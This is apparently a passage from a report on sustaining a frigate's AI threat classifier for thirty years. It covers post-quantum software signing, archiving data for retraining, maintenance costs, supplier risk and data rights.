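
| Year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer the new methods for signing software, where they are available |
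| 2027 | Use them in all newly acquired systems |
| 2030 | Sign software only with them, and have all equipment capable of using them |
| 2031 | Have every national security system resistant to quantum computers |

The dates for signing software come from Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024), and the date for new acquisitions comes from Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*. Mondaq gives 2035 as the final deadline, but Stern (2026), of the NSA, gave 2031 in a March talk, and a navy would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Older ships are included because equipment already in service needs upgrading unless it has a waiver (NSA, 2024). Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* gives the end of 2031 as the deadline for other important federal systems to change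 their signatures.

The NSA gave software signatures an early deadline because the part of a device that checks them is hard to replace. If a chip on the frigate can check only RSA, new software cannot fix it. The navy should therefore buy computers whose signature check and root keys it can replace, and change them in this order:

1. An update signed with the old keys installs software that can check both old and new signatures.
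2. The holders of the old root keys sign a list that contains the new root keys.
3. For a year or so, the ship accepts only updates with both kinds of signature.
4. When every ship has confirmed the change, the holders of the new root keys sign a list without the old ones.

The navy must finish before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a forger could otherwise use the first two steps to install his own keys. If the navy is too late, technicians will have to visit every ship to install the new root keys by hand.

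The archive has a similar problem, because somebody who can forge old signatures in 2045 could create a false recording that appears to date from 2028. The navy can prevent this by listing the hashes of all its recordings and signing the list with a new method while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

### Hash-based signatures

One replacement relies only on hashes. A computer can calculate a hash quickly but cannot practically work backwards from it to the input, and no known quantum method changes this if the hash is long enough.

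Suppose a signer wants to sign a message of two digits, each 0 or 1. For each digit, she chooses two secret random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and she publishes the hashes of all four. To sign 01, she reveals the number for 0 in the first position and the number for 1 in the second. Anyone can hash these two numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. A forger can't sign 11, because he lacks the number for 1 in the first position.

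If she later signs 10 with the same key, all four numbers become public and a forger can sign anything. Each key can therefore safely sign only once.

LMS and XMSS, the hash-based methods in CNSA 2.0, use more compact one-time keys and join many of them in a tree. The signer hashes the public part of each one-time key, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The ship stores only this last hash, called the root. Each signature includes the few neighbouring hashes that the ship needs to recalculate the root.

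A tree of height 10 joins 2^10, or 1,024, one-time keys, so it can sign 1,024 times. Whether this is enough for the frigate depends on what the navy signs:

| What the key signs | Signatures in thirty years | How long a tree of height 10 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One manifest for each update | 360 | All thirty years, with 664 signatures left |
| Four files for each update, signed separately | 1,440 | 21 years and 4 months |
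| One notice a day | About 10,960 | Less than 3 years |

Signing a manifest that lists all the files therefore uses far fewer keys than signing the files separately. A tree of height 15 has 32,768 keys, enough for any row of the table, but takes 32 times as long to create. Some versions of these methods join several trees to allow more signatures, but the NSA permits only single trees, as Stern (2024) explains in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*.

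The signing device must count the keys it has used and never use one twice. Encryption Consulting warns that any reuse breaks the security of these methods. Restoring an ordinary backup can cause reuse. If a device fails after signature 147 and technicians restore a copy made after signature 140, the restored device will use keys 141 to 147 again. The spare device should therefore have its own tree, whose root the ships already trust.

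The NSA also allows ML-DSA, a method with no fixed limit on signatures and no counter to protect. It relies on mathematical problems that researchers have studied for less time than hashes, so an unexpected weakness is more likely. The frigate's navy could use hash-based signatures for the root keys, which sign about once a year, and ML-DSA for the daily notices. If someone broke ML-DSA, the root holders could still replace it.

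### What to keep for retraining in year 25

The original sensor recordings are the most useful things to preserve. The frigate's classifier takes 20 input values, which software calculates from the recordings. If engineers keep only those values, they can't go back and calculate a 21st for a later model. A-RCI's engineers could compare software versions years apart because submarines recorded the hydrophones' raw signals.

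Engineers also need everything that turned the recordings into a model, and each item becomes unusable in its own way:

| What to keep | How it can fail by year 25 |
|---|---|
| Recordings | Drives decay, or no current program reads the file format |
| Labels and provenance | Nobody knows what an abbreviation meant or how sure the analyst was |
| Training code, libraries, settings and seeds | A library has disappeared from the internet |
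| Test sets and past results | Trainers have seen every recording, or the pass marks no longer fit the threats |
| Old computers, or programs that imitate them | The last spare part has gone |
| Keys that decrypt the archive | The only copy was on a device that somebody threw away |

Keeping recordings readable for thirty years is harder than finding room for them. If the fleet records 500 encounters a month and keeps a 90-second clip of each from one camera, thirty years of clips fill about 10 terabytes, which a single modern drive can hold. But drives fail. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the navy makes three copies and nobody checks them for 25 years, the chance of losing all three is about 6%. If staff check them every year and replace any that have failed, it is about 0.02%. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the navy should keep the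 copies in different places and on different types of storage.

An emulator, a program that makes a new computer imitate an old one, can keep old code running after the original hardware is gone. Emulation is slow, but a computer from 2050 will probably be fast enough to compensate. Reproducing a graphics processor's exact rounding is harder. For a small classifier, the navy could avoid this problem by keeping a simple version of the training program that uses an ordinary processor and adds numbers in a fixed order.

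The U.S. Navy has already faced a milder form of this problem. Jacobus and colleagues wanted to compare new submarine software with the system it would replace, but they had only a limited ability to play recorded data through the old system, so they used modern rewrites of its algorithms. The rewrites are a reasonable substitute, but their errors may differ from those of the original.

A new sensor can make old recordings less useful. If the frigate receives a new radar in year 15, a model trained on the old radar's echoes may perform badly. While some ships still have the old radar, the navy should send one of them to sea with a ship that has the new one and record the same contacts on both. Engineers could then learn how to convert the old recordings to resemble the new radar's, which matters most for threats that the new radar has not yet recorded.

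People are the hardest to keep. If the frigate's retraining team has six members and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will remain after 25 years. Written instructions help, but the people who write them tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Once a year, the navy could ask an engineer who has never worked on the classifier to rebuild an old release using only the archive. Any question the engineer has to ask a colleague would reveal a gap in the instructions.

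### How much work maintenance takes

Few public studies estimate how much work it takes to maintain a military AI model. Two of the most detailed come from the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, but both are by U.S. Army officers and neither deals with ships.

Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023), in *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that military planners have largely overlooked the work of maintaining AI systems. They cite an older estimate that operating and maintenance make up 72% of a weapons programme's cost to its owner, and a finding that about 85% of those later costs are determined by the time officials approve the requirements. A navy that first considers retraining its AI after the ship enters service may therefore have missed its best chance to make retraining affordable.

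In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) estimate the labour costs for one invented model that recognises threats in pictures from Army vehicles. In their example, a brigade uses the model in one major training rotation and one or two smaller exercises a year. They multiply the hours for each task by an hourly rate, and stress that the figures are illustrative.

Maintenance by contractors alone would cost about $30.2 million for nine brigades over twenty years. A mixed arrangement, in which soldiers retrain and monitor the model while contractors replace and certify it once a year and help with labelling, would save about $11.6 million. The saving depends on the hourly rates. Those for soldiers consist of salary and a few dollars for training, and probably leave out housing, health care and pensions, so the real saving may be smaller. The rates for contractors may also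 leave out overheads.

The table gives a first estimate for the frigate, based on the same hours. It uses the study's figures for routine work at a home base and its contractor rates, on the assumption that every monthly update requires each of the first three tasks once.

| Task | Hours each time | Times a year | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 32 | 12 | 384 | $23,040 |
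| Collecting and labelling data | 120 | 12 | 1,440 | $57,600 |
| Monitoring the data and the model | 160 | 12 | 1,920 | $115,200 |
| Replacing and certifying the model design | 180 | 1 | 180 | $21,600 |
| Total | | | 3,924 | $217,440 |

This is a little more than two full-time jobs, or about $6.5 million over thirty years without inflation. Retraining accounts for only a tenth of the hours. The estimate excludes independent tests, backdoor scans, approval and trials at sea, so the true figure for a warship would be much higher. Ten frigates that share one model would share most of the cost, though.

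Under the mixed arrangement, officers and sailors would retrain the model, but they usually change posts every few years, so they would leave sooner than civilian specialists. This is a drawback for a ship that serves thirty years. A navy could instead give the monthly work to its own long-serving civilian engineers, which would also make the navy less dependent on a supplier.

### When the supplier fails or disagrees

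If the frigate's supplier has a 3% chance each year of going bankrupt, leaving the business or falling out with the navy, the chance of this happening at least once in thirty years is about 60% (1 − 0.97^30). The navy should assume it will probably have to change suppliers.

Whether another company can take over depends largely on data rights, the terms that govern who may use technical information. American defence contracts have three main levels. With limited rights, the government may use the information itself but generally may not give it to a competing company for manufacture. Government purpose rights allow it to share the information with other companies for government work. Unlimited rights allow any use. Cruickshank and Kohtz recommend at least government purpose rights for AI systems. They cite research by the think tank RAND, which found that programme offices often misunderstood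 these rights. Suppliers would label information "proprietary", and officials would accept the label rather than go to court.

The frigate's contract should explicitly grant rights to the weights, training code, labels and test tools, because with the weights alone, the navy could run the model but not retrain it. It should also let the ship keep using its current model after the agreement ends.

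Some suppliers will refuse to hand over their code. Escrow is a compromise in which the supplier deposits the code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops support. For classified material, the third party would have to be a government laboratory. A deposit made only when the ship enters service would be 240 updates out of date after twenty years. It may also lack a file that nobody realized was needed. The supplier should renew the deposit with every update, and the laboratory should try to build a working model from it once a year.

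A second source, another company able to do the same work, gives better protection but costs more. A-RCI has depended heavily on one contractor, Lockheed Martin, which DOT&E names in both its 2008 and 2022 reports. The U.S. Navy (2021) intended to negotiate with only one supplier for three rounds of sonar hardware. It has since published notices exploring two alternatives. In one, it seeks candidates to be the main integrator under a single ten-year contract. In the other, it proposes to qualify several companies, which would compete for individual orders. Both notices are market research, so the Navy may adopt neither alternative.

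The frigate's navy could pay a second company to retrain the classifier once a year from the same archive. This would keep that company ready to take over, and its model would be useful for comparison when a scanner flagged a possible backdoor.

A financially healthy supplier may also become unavailable. The Pentagon's 2026 conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that politics or contract terms can put a military customer's access to a model in doubt, however well the model works. The risk is greatest when the customer rents a model that runs on the supplier's computers. Cruickshank and Kohtz add that this arrangement needs a working connection and can become very expensive with heavy use. A frigate with its own copy of the model's weights could keep running its classifier after a dispute, but the model would gradually become outdated.

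A replacement model from another company would make different mistakes, even if it were equally accurate. The navy should therefore test it as a new network design, including trials at sea, and give the crew a new list of its weaknesses. If this took a year, the old model would go that long without an update, unless the navy's own engineers could retrain it.

### A checklist by year of service

The dates below are based on the assumption that the frigate enters service at the start of 2027, so 2030 is its fourth year and 2031 its fifth.

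| Year of service | What the navy should do |
|---|---|
| Before service | Buy the rights to retrain the model. Install replaceable signature checks and root keys. Leave space, power and cooling for new computers. |
| Every year | Check every copy of the archive. Have a newcomer rebuild an old release. Build a model from the supplier's deposit. Count the signatures left in each tree. |
| 4 (2030) | Sign updates only with quantum-resistant methods. Install the first new computers and compare the model's scores on old and new. |
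| 5 (2031) | Remove the last old keys from the ship. Sign the archive's list of hashes again. |
| 10 | Replace the signing devices without reusing any one-time keys. Rewrite pass marks that date from before the ship entered service. |
| 15 | If the ship receives a new radar, record the same contacts with the old and new types. Invite other companies to compete for the retraining contract. |
| 20 | Decide whether the ship will serve beyond year 30, and budget for updates until it retires. Replace any signature tree that will run out in year 22. |
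| 25 | Retrain the model from scratch with a team that includes none of its original engineers. |
| 30 | Erase the weights and cancel the ship's own keys. Pass the recordings, labels and test sets to the next class of ship. |
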